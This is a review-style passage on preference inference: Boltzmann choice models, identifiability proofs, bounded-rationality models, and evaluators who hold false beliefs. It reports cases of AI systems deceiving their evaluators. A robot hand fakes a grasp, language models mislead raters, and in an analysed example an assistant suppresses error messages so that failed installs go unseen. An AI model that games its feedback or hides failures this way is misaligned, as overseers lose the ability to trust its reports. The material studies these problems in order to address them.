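# Inferring human values from choices when people reason with limited capacity and think in abstractions

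## What does it take to infer a person's values from their choices?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person values from their choices. Economists use it to predict how people would respond to an untried tax or price. Computer scientists use it to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that each starts by assuming people choose what they expect to serve them best, given their beliefs about what will follow. A choice therefore depends on both values and beliefs, but an observer sees only the choice. People also cannot hold a belief about every detail of a complicated situation, so the beliefs behind their choices are often partial, coarse or wrong.

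In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented an algorithm that learned tasks from human comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method in full. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to the goal. The algorithm fitted a scoring function to these picks, and the robot trained to score well. About 900 picks were enough to teach it a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, reports that in a grasping task, one robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

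Nobody on that project valued a hand hovering in front of an object. The evaluators' approval was good evidence about what they believed they saw. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, retell the case with a ball and suggest a different remedy from the white lines. If the algorithm's designers had known that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they could have treated the approval as approval of holding the ball, and trained the robot to do that. Lang and Forré also point to later cases of the same kind. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024), language models misled human evaluators who were short of time or expertise into rating answers and computer programs as better than they were.

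### States, trajectories and returns

A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including the position and speed of every finger joint and of the ball. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the full history of states from start to end, along with the robot's actions where they matter. The *return function* G scores each trajectory by the person's values, so G is high if the hand ends up holding the ball and low if the hand ends up hovering. A *reward function* R scores each state or transition, for instance by giving a point for every moment the ball is in the air. The return is *additive* if G is the sum of these rewards, possibly with later ones discounted. An *observation* is what the person sees of a trajectory before choosing, here a video from one camera. A *belief* is what the person thinks the trajectory was after seeing that video.

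Lang and Forré explain why asking a person for G(ξ) directly tends to fail, even though it would be simpler than inferring it from choices. The person may never see the whole trajectory, or may lack the skill to judge it, as with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. Even someone who understands everything may be unable to put a number on how good it is. Comparisons solve only this last problem, since a person can pick the better of two clips without using numbers.

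### From values to choices

To reason backwards from choices, an observer needs a rule that runs forwards. The usual one in machine learning is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the person picks the better one. When β is near zero, the person is about equally likely to pick either. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better one approaches 1 (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

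Suppose a real grasp is worth 3 to the evaluator, a hand hovering in front of the ball is worth 1, β is 1, and the evaluator can tell the two apart. The gap is 2, so the evaluator picks the real grasp with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. With β at 0.5, the probability drops to about 73%. For a given β, only the gap matters, so returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities.

Economists derive this formula differently. In Rawat and Rust's derivation, each option has a value that the observer can hope to learn plus a random extra that only the chooser knows, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If the extras follow the extreme value distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule, with 1/β as the spread of the extras. Machine learning researchers usually treat the 12% of cases in which the evaluator picks the hovering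 hand as mistakes, whereas economists treat them as correct choices made for reasons the observer cannot see. The algebra below works under either interpretation, though the two would lead to rather different views of what the recovered G leaves out.

### From choices back to values

A quantity is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would leave only one possible value for it. Identifiability comes before questions of sample size because observing more choices cannot distinguish two return functions that would lead a person to make the same choices with the same frequencies.

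Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that when a person fully sees the trajectories they compare, their Boltzmann-rational comparisons determine G up to an additive constant, provided the observer knows β. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and explain it in two steps.

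The first step goes from a probability to a gap. If the person compares the same two trajectories over and over, the share of times p that they pick the first one settles down to the exact probability in the Boltzmann rule. That probability rises steadily with the gap G₁ − G₂, so each value of p belongs to one gap and no other. Solving the rule for the gap gives

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

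With β at 1 and p at 0.88 this comes to 2, the gap that went into the example above.

The second step uses these gaps to find the returns. We can choose any trajectory as a reference, such as a clip in which the hand lies idle, and compare every other trajectory with it. If the evaluator prefers the real grasp to the idle hand 95% of the time and the hovering hand to the idle hand 73% of the time, the formula gives gaps of about 3 and 1. If the idle hand has an unknown return c, then hovering has a return of about c + 1 and grasping about c + 3. The same calculation works for every other trajectory, so it determines G up to the constant c.

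The observer can also use the data to check whether the evaluator follows the rule. The two comparisons with the idle hand imply that the evaluator will prefer grasping to hovering 88% of the time, and the observer can test this against the evaluator's actual choices. Ten trajectories have only nine unknown gaps but 45 possible pairs, so many comparisons could reveal that an evaluator does not follow the rule.

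The missing constant doesn't affect which choice is best, because adding the same number to G for every trajectory never changes which course of action has the highest expected return. Lang and colleagues conclude that comparisons of this kind completely determine the best policy, or rule for choosing actions. If β is also unknown, the observer learns G only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, because doubling β and halving every difference in G leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is still enough to rank trajectories, and gambles over trajectories, correctly.

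Comparisons of full trajectories do not uniquely determine the reward function. Suppose a clip ends when the hand holds the ball or when time runs out, and ignore discounting. One reward function gives 2 points when the hand closes on the ball. Another gives 1 point when the hand reaches the ball and 1 more when it closes, but takes the first point back if the hand moves away or time runs out. Every full trajectory earns the same total under both, so these comparisons cannot distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues characterise all such rearrangements of reward, known as potential shaping. They also show that the ambiguity disappears if the person can compare fragments as well, since comparing a single transition with an empty clip reveals that transition's reward directly. For most purposes, knowing the return G is enough, because G is what the robot should maximise.

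### Why the errors help

Skalse and colleagues find that the choices of a person who makes Boltzmann errors reveal more about their values than the choices of someone who never errs. The reason is in the first step of their proof. Someone who never errs always picks the better trajectory, however small the difference in value, so their choices reveal only how they rank the trajectories. Boltzmann errors become less frequent as that difference grows, so the error rate also reveals how much better one trajectory is than another.

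Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem depends heavily on the precise form of the errors, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal distances. What people compare matters too. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a finding by Knox and colleagues (2024) that rewards are easier to identify if people judge a clip by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available, than if they add up the rewards they see.

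This inference also depends heavily on unlimited data. At β = 1 and a gap of 10, the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 tries. An observer with a few hundred comparisons would almost certainly see no errors, and so could conclude only that the gap is large.

### What the proof takes for granted

The two steps are easy because the setting relies on strong assumptions about the person. It assumes that they see and understand both trajectories completely and make only random errors. The usual formulation also assumes that they value a history as the sum of the values of its states.

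The robot hand example violates the assumption that the person fully sees and understands the options. Suppose the evaluator who values a grasp at 3 and an idle hand at 0 mistakes the hovering hand for a grasp on video. They now prefer hovering to idling 95% of the time, and choose between hovering and grasping with equal probability. An observer who applies the formula concludes that hovering is worth as much as grasping. The check described above doesn't detect the error, because the three percentages are perfectly consistent, and more comparisons only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if a trajectory always produces the same observation, the standard method recovers how good each trajectory looks to the person, up to a constant. To do better, the observer needs some account of what the person believes on seeing each observation.

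Economists call this difficulty the identification problem, and Rawat and Rust measure its size when the observer watches someone act rather than compare clips. Behaviour reveals only differences in value between the actions available to a person in a given state, and those values depend partly on the person's beliefs about the consequences. For a problem with ten states and three actions, they count 321 unknown numbers in a full description of the person's discounting, rewards and beliefs, of which 300 are beliefs. The person's behaviour supplies only 20 numbers from which to infer them.

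Choices alone do not reveal both a person's values and their beliefs, so an observer needs outside knowledge or assumptions about one to infer the other. To infer values, economists commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That may be reasonable for someone who has made the same decision many times, but it is plainly false of the evaluators in front of that video. An observer can also start from known values and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win the game they are serving. Anderson and colleagues set the value of winning at 1 and of losing at 0, put some limits on the form the beliefs could take, and used the directions in which the players served to infer what they believed about their chances.

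Assuming that errors are random is also a strong assumption. Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance of an error depends only on the gap in returns, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also err in regular, predictable ways. Anyone using the rule to infer values would mistake a consistent bias towards one kind of clip for a preference for it.

Unlike the other two, additivity is never used in the proof. Both steps treat G as a list of numbers, one for each trajectory, and work whether or not those numbers are sums. Additivity is nevertheless very common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the main methods for learning from human behaviour and feedback as built on the idea that people approximately maximise a sum of rewards over time, and recent theory such as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) still attaches a reward to each pair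 of state and action.

Additivity reduces the number of quantities that must be inferred. With ten possible states, there are up to 100,000 trajectories of five states, and without further structure each needs its own comparison with the reference. If the return is a sum of rewards over states, ten rewards determine all of these comparisons. Lang and Forré forgo this simplification from the start and define G directly on trajectories, with no underlying reward function.

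## How can limited reasoning be modelled, and can choices tell it apart from values?

The Boltzmann rule uses a single number, β, to represent everything that can make a person's choices differ from their values. It describes how often people err, but not the direction or causes of their errors. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A Boltzmann model could predict this person's behaviour very well by giving smoking a high value, but it would still be wrong about what they value.

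*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most of us would recognise this as the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. But the Boltzmann rule treats errors as random, with no consistent direction, so it gives an observer no reason to prefer this explanation to its opposite, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

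The rule also ignores how hard a choice is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that walks to an orange star rather than a blue one. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but takes more searching to find, and the agent settles for the blue star. Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the options' true values, which are the same in both mazes, so no single value of β can explain why the choice changed.

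### Similar options

The Boltzmann rule also has trouble with options that resemble each other. With more than two options, it gives each one a weight of exp(βG), and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle by a path on the left or an equally good path on the right. The rule predicts that they will go left half the time. If we add two paths on the right that are almost identical to the one already there, there are four equal weights, and the predicted chance of going left falls to a quarter.

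Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested a case like this in *LESS is More* on 77 people recruited online. Of the 40 who saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Of the 37 who saw one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% did. The first group's choices give the left path about 0.9 times the weight of a right path, so the Boltzmann rule predicts that 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 23%, of the second group would choose the left.

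The paper's own model, LESS, divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. The three paths on the right then together get the weight of one path, and the prediction stays at 47.5%. A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not that of LESS, although 37 people are too few to exclude many other rules.

This matters most when an observer learns from demonstrations, because the observer compares a demonstrated trajectory with every other trajectory the person could have taken. The Boltzmann rule makes the chosen trajectory look improbable if many similar ones would have done as well, so the observer learns too little from it, and too much from a trajectory with few similar alternatives. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand, and inferred each person's preferences several times using different samples of alternative trajectories.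 With small samples, LESS gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule in two of the three tasks. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent.

For comparisons between two clips, the correction doesn't change the choice probabilities, because similarity is symmetric and LESS divides both weights by the same number. The identifiability proof for pairwise comparisons therefore holds despite this objection, but it doesn't hold when people make systematic errors.

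### False beliefs and temptation

One way to deal with systematic errors is to build them into the model of the person. Evans and colleagues simulate a person who walks around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. This person has a value for each restaurant, beliefs about which are open, some random error in choosing steps, and possibly a bias towards whatever is close.

They model this weakness as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. A larger k means a more impatient person. With k at 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts for $55, so the person prefers $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts for about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days for about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is available immediately, and the person changes their mind and takes it.

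In an illustrative version of one of the restaurant examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café seven steps away. Her route passes a doughnut shop after five steps, and another branch of the same shop is four steps from where she started. A doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −5 one step later, while the café is worth 6 on arrival and another 6 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 12 in total and a doughnut 5. With the discount rate k set to 1, the café is still ahead at the start, at 1.42 against 1.17 for the nearer doughnut shop and 0.95 for the farther one. Four steps later, the doughnut shop on her route is one step away and is worth 3.33, while the café is worth 2.70, so Alice goes in and has a doughnut.

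Evans and colleagues call a person like Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth, who has similar values but is *sophisticated*, foresees that she would change her mind too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

An observer who sees only the route can now use Bayes' rule to infer the values, beliefs, impatience, type and random error behind it. For each combination of these on a grid of possibilities, the observer calculates how likely the observed steps would be. They multiply this by how plausible the combination was beforehand, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

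Alice's route is wasteful whichever restaurant she prefers. If she wanted a doughnut, there was a closer shop, and if she wanted the café, she shouldn't have stopped. The calculation therefore leaves two main explanations, which are that Alice makes many random errors or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set off for it, but not very much more, because she stopped at the shop on the way. Her mistake gives both a lower and an upper limit on how much more she values the café, which an efficient walk there would not have done.

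Values are harder to infer when the observer doesn't know what the person believes. Suppose Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The observer therefore has to consider possible combinations of beliefs and values.

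To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the person in the grid had accurate beliefs and had already seen that person go to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds also ranked highest in the model, and false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the model.

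The last experiment tested inference about values most directly. Fifty people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation gave the doughnut shop the higher probability. Of the human judges, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true split may be even. Agreeing with human judges also doesn't prove the model accurate, since nobody knows the true values of an imaginary diner. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

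### Planners who stop searching

Alice plans her whole route and then abandons it, but many people don't plan that far ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it reaches a limit, carries out what it has, and then searches again.

In one test environment, the agent wants one of three gems in a maze of locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent first draws a random search budget, the number of possible future situations it will examine. It then searches with A*, a standard algorithm, with some randomness added. A* favours situations with the lowest total of the steps needed to reach them and a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. When the budget runs out, the agent heads for the last situation it selected, which is usually a promising one. It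 draws a new budget when it gets there or when something unexpected happens.

An agent like this can fail completely. In one example, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys. An observer who knows how such agents plan can still work out that it wants the blue gem.

The observer does this by keeping a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. With every new step, the observer extends any plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit that step. This saves a lot of computation because the observer never has to find the complete best plan for every possible goal.

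Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to guess the agent's goal at regular points along ten trajectories, six of which included detours or failures. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with those from the limited-search model and at 0.51 with those from a Boltzmann model. The difference was clearest when the agent turned back for a key it had missed. People took the change of direction as a sign that they had guessed wrong, but the Boltzmann model continued to favour the original goal because Boltzmann agents sometimes undo their own steps by accident.

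The limited-search model was more accurate than the Boltzmann model in three of four environments. Three quarters of the way through each trajectory, it ranked the right goal first 74% of the time with the gems, compared with 33% for the Boltzmann model. The figures were 91% and 56% in a game of spelling words with blocks, and 87% and 5% in a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible goals. In a simple taxi game, the Boltzmann model was more accurate, at 92% compared with 67%.

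Much of this gap comes from the amount of computation the Boltzmann model needs. In the larger environments, its calculations often reached their limit before settling on an answer. When it had the full trajectories in advance and could concentrate on the relevant situations, it scored 80%, 96% and 100% in the first three environments. The trajectories also came from simulated agents that planned either optimally or exactly as the limited-search model assumes. A more realistic test used trajectories from five people, and the limited-search model found the right goal 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks.

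In all these tests, the observer has a short list of possible goals that includes the right one. More recent work doesn't give the observer a list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer sees someone put the letter i on the letter n, proposes "pink" as a possible word, and tests that goal against a limited planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) expresses possible intentions as Python programs and tests them against a robot planner with limited reasoning about tasks and movements.

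### Inferring how far someone thinks ahead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the typical search budget in advance, whereas Jacob and colleagues try to infer it from behaviour, along with the person's values. They assume that people reason by an *anytime algorithm*, which improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. For instance, someone who looks 20 moves ahead first looks 1 move ahead, then 2, and so on. An observer can therefore calculate what the person would do with every budget up to 20 using about as much computation as for 20 alone. For any proposed set of values, the observer averages these predictions, weighting each budget by how often the person uses it. The best explanation is the combination of values and mix of budgets that makes the observed actions most likely.

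Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents could look 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model correctly predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, so the researchers suspected that its mistakes came entirely from errors in the inferred values of the exits. The method recovered how far the agents looked ahead much better than what they wanted, even with simulated data and the right model of planning.

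On human data, the gain in accuracy was small or absent. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other person will understand the words. Across groups of players with different skill, the budget model identified the colour 84.0% of the time and a Boltzmann model 83.9%. When the researchers instead grouped the rounds of the game by difficulty, the Boltzmann model was slightly more accurate. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, while a model that varied how widely players explored predicted 43.8%.

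The budgets were more informative. Stronger chess players seemed to search further, as did players with stronger opponents or more time. The least successful speakers in the colour game seemed not to think about their listener at all. But the models assume that chess players want to win and that speakers want the listener to understand. The results are therefore evidence that an observer can measure limited reasoning when the values are already known, which is easier than inferring both at once.

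Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer both rewards and foresight, and let a person's foresight change from moment to moment. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps (2, 3, 5 and 10 for the pedestrians). Each planner uses a learned estimate of the rewards after its last step. The method then learns how much weight to give each planner in each state.

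In episodes held out from training, this method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers' actions. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. However, both methods learned consistent reward functions, so allowing for limited foresight seems to have improved the account of how these people planned more than of what they wanted.

Researchers now model other limits besides foresight. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models limited memory, and Rawat and Rust describe work on *rational inattention*, in which learning about one's situation takes effort. Considering more possible limits adds more ways to explain the same behaviour.

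### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's values cannot be inferred from their behaviour without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* p, which includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases and turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and wants to recover R.

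Suppose Alice chooses between a doughnut shop and a café every day, and always chooses doughnuts. If she values one more than the other, there are two possible reward functions. There are also four possible planners, if we ignore random error:

| Planner | Alice values doughnuts more | Alice values the café more |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what she values more | Doughnuts | Café |
| Chooses what she values less | Café | Doughnuts |
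| Always chooses doughnuts | Doughnuts | Doughnuts |
| Always chooses the café | Café | Café |

Four of the eight combinations fit what Alice does. She values doughnuts more in two of them and the café more in the other two. An observer who started with no opinion about which planner Alice has would learn nothing about her values from her choices, however many lunches they watched.

The general proof is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Every reward function therefore fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) for a machine that tries to act on the person's behalf anyway. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

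Watching Alice in more situations may not separate her values from her reasoning. Every planner has a reversed version that treats good as bad and bad as good, and pairing it with the reversed reward function produces the same choices in every situation. Random errors don't remove this ambiguity. If Alice chooses doughnuts 88% of the time, the Boltzmann rule fits with β at 1 and doughnuts worth 2 more than the café, but it fits equally well with β at −1 and doughnuts worth 2 less. The identifiability result for pairwise comparisons avoids this ambiguity only because it assumes that β is positive.

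Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, also fails to rule out these alternatives, however contrived they may seem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

The argument starts from the fact that any explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But some empty explanations are hardly more complicated than the behaviour. One has a planner that simply produces the behaviour and a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another has a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Both are close to the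 simplest explanations possible, and neither reveals anything about what the person values.

The true explanation is probably much more complicated. A good account of Alice's planner would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price she is willing to pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complicated, but do not prove it. They do prove that the true explanation and its complete reversal are about equally simple, so a machine that favoured simpler explanations would have no basis for choosing Alice's values over their exact opposite.

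These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. They also depend on allowing every conceivable planner. With fewer planners to choose from, behaviour can rule out some explanations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives an example with 100 simulated drives by a driver who pays different amounts of attention to ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Even with adjustable rewards, random error and discounting, the best-fitting model of a fully attentive driver failed to capture the driver's behaviour. Such a failure is a reason to look for a limit on the driver's attention, but only because the range of planners was restricted.

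### Beliefs and values multiply

Economists found a related problem that remains even when people reason perfectly. Suppose someone always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and is indifferent between receiving one unit of something if it rains and one unit if it stays dry. One explanation is that they think rain has a probability of 1/2 and value a unit equally in either weather. Another is that they think rain has a probability of 1/4 and value a unit three times as much in the rain:

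1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1

Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, where a "state" is one of the ways things might turn out, such as rain. Offering the person more bets on the weather doesn't help. A bet's value is the probability of rain times the value of what they get if it rains, plus the probability of dry weather times the value of what they get if it stays dry. Choices depend only on these products. If we halve someone's odds of rain and double the value of everything they could receive in the rain, they will rank every bet as before.

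The usual solution is to assume that a unit is worth the same in every state. This is often reasonable for money but much less so for umbrellas or health insurance. The assumption also can't be used when the return function assigns value to whole trajectories, because the weather is then part of the trajectory and can affect its value.

The evaluators of the robot hand pose the same problem, since they could have approved of a hovering hand because of a mistaken belief or because they valued hovering. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses this kind of ambiguity for AI agents whose picture of the world is only partly identifiable. It examines the range of actions possible in a new situation across all the pictures that fit the agent's behaviour, rather than trying to single out one.

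### Assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which values are plausible. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. All the models of limited planning described above also rely on them, for instance by treating people as searching for ways to get what they want and sometimes stopping too early.

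The weakest useful assumption is probably that people do reasonably well at getting what they want. This rules out the second row of Alice's table, in which all her values are reversed, but not the third, in which she has doughnuts out of habit, so the observer has to decide how common such habits are.

It also doesn't help much in choosing between two sensible explanations. Shah and colleagues consider an observer who explains the late student by hyperbolic discounting instead of the planning fallacy. The observer might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that acted on this conclusion might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

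### Tasks with known goals

Another approach is to study how people plan when we already know what they want. The tennis study by Anderson and colleagues used a similar approach to study beliefs, assuming that servers want to win. Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a simulated person plans by training a neural network to predict the person's behaviour on tasks with known rewards. They then kept the network fixed and, on new tasks, adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched the person's behaviour.

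The experiments used several kinds of simulated people on a small grid. Some were naive or sophisticated discounters like Alice and Beth, others were over- or underconfident about where their next step would take them, and others could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the estimates far more than its flexibility improved them. A second method, which learned the planner and rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal, was more robust to different kinds of people but had the same problem.

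This is a limitation of the networks available in 2019, and a better network could change the result. The more lasting difficulty is the assumption that people plan in the same way on tasks with known and unknown goals. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life, such as being patient with money but not with doughnuts.

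How much choices reveal about a person's reasoning also depends on the task. Someone who looks two steps ahead and someone who looks ten steps ahead will behave identically if everything they want is one step away. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) is about choosing environments that reveal such differences.

A person's bias can make their values easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

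### Independent evidence about beliefs

In the rain example, we have already assumed that the person plans perfectly, so the observer needs evidence about what they believe. In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using the choices a person would make if they knew the probabilities. Suppose we ask the person to imagine that the chance of rain is exactly 1/2. If they are still indifferent between the two bets, they must value a unit equally in either weather, and their real belief must also be 1/2. If they now consider the rain bet three times as valuable as the other, their real belief must be 1/4. This works only if people can predict their own choices in an imaginary situation.

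Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state comes about. People can change their chances of illness or a car accident, for example, though they can do little about the rain. How much someone would give up to make one state more likely depends on how much better off they would be in it, which bets alone do not reveal.

Asking the person how likely they think rain is would be simpler, but an unpaid answer depends on their honesty and self-knowledge. Paying for accuracy brings back the original problem, because the payment is a bet on the weather. Under the standard payment schemes, someone who thinks the chance of rain is 1/4 but values money three times as much if it rains as if it stays dry would do best to report 1/2.

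Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand whose opponent is betting as though his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, from the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and believe, from his confidence, that she is behind. These two reward functions are exact opposites, so to tell which one she has, we need to know what she believes about his cards. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program and understood what each part referred to, we could check whether it used the cards or his behaviour. A more practical method is to watch her play a hand when she knows his cards.

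That method works because it replaces an unknown belief with a known one. With the robot hand, the observer knows which video the evaluator watched, but not what the evaluator concluded from it.

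## What can be inferred if a person's beliefs range over full trajectories?

Lang and colleagues represent an evaluator's beliefs after an observation as a probability for each possible trajectory. B(ξ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to trajectory ξ after seeing observation o. The *belief matrix* B contains these probabilities, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each row adds up to 1, but the beliefs don't have to be accurate or follow Bayes' rule.

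The evaluator judges an observation by its expected return. This is the average of G over all trajectories, weighted by the probabilities in that observation's row, and matrix notation abbreviates it to (B·G)(o). The choices then follow the Boltzmann rule, with expected returns in place of true ones:

P(o₁ preferred to o₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β((B·G)(o₁) − (B·G)(o₂))))

If the evaluator sees everything, each row contains a single 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier rule.

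### An assistant that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant sets up a computer. It first installs drivers for the graphics card, and this is worth 1 point to the evaluator. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a short instruction that makes the installation command discard any error messages. If the installation fails, the log then contains no trace of the failure. This subtracts a further r points, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

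The evaluator sees only the log. If it mentions the drivers and nothing else, they think there is a probability p_H that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assume that it stopped. If the log reports that CUDA is installed, they think there is a probability p_W that the assistant left error messages switched on. Leaving out the cases in which the assistant skips the drivers, the belief matrix looks like this, with the return of each trajectory in brackets:

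| Log | Stopped (1) | Hidden failure (−4 − r) | Visible failure (−4) | Success, errors on (11) | Success, errors off (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 1 − p_H | p_H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers, then an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drivers, then CUDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | p_W | 1 − p_W |

Multiplying each row by the returns gives the expected return of each log. The error log is worth −4 and the CUDA log 11. The drivers-only log is worth

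(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

Suppose r is 1, β is 1 and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. The drivers-only log then has an expected return of −2, while a visible failure has a return of −4, so the evaluator prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time. If they could see what had happened, they would compare −5 with −4 and prefer the visible failure 73% of the time.

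### What a learner infers if it ignores beliefs

Because the standard method assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it recovers how good each trajectory looks. Lang and colleagues call this G_obs, and it equals the expected return of the trajectory's log:

G_obs(ξ) = (B·G)(O(ξ))

Here O(ξ) is the observation that trajectory ξ produces. An assistant trained on G_obs will look for the policy with the highest average G_obs, which they call J_obs, rather than the highest average true return, J. With r at 1, p_H at 0.5 and a 50% chance that CUDA installs successfully, the main options after installing the drivers compare as follows:

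| Policy | True return (J) | How good it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with errors on | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors off | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy is to leave error messages on, but the assistant learns to turn them off.

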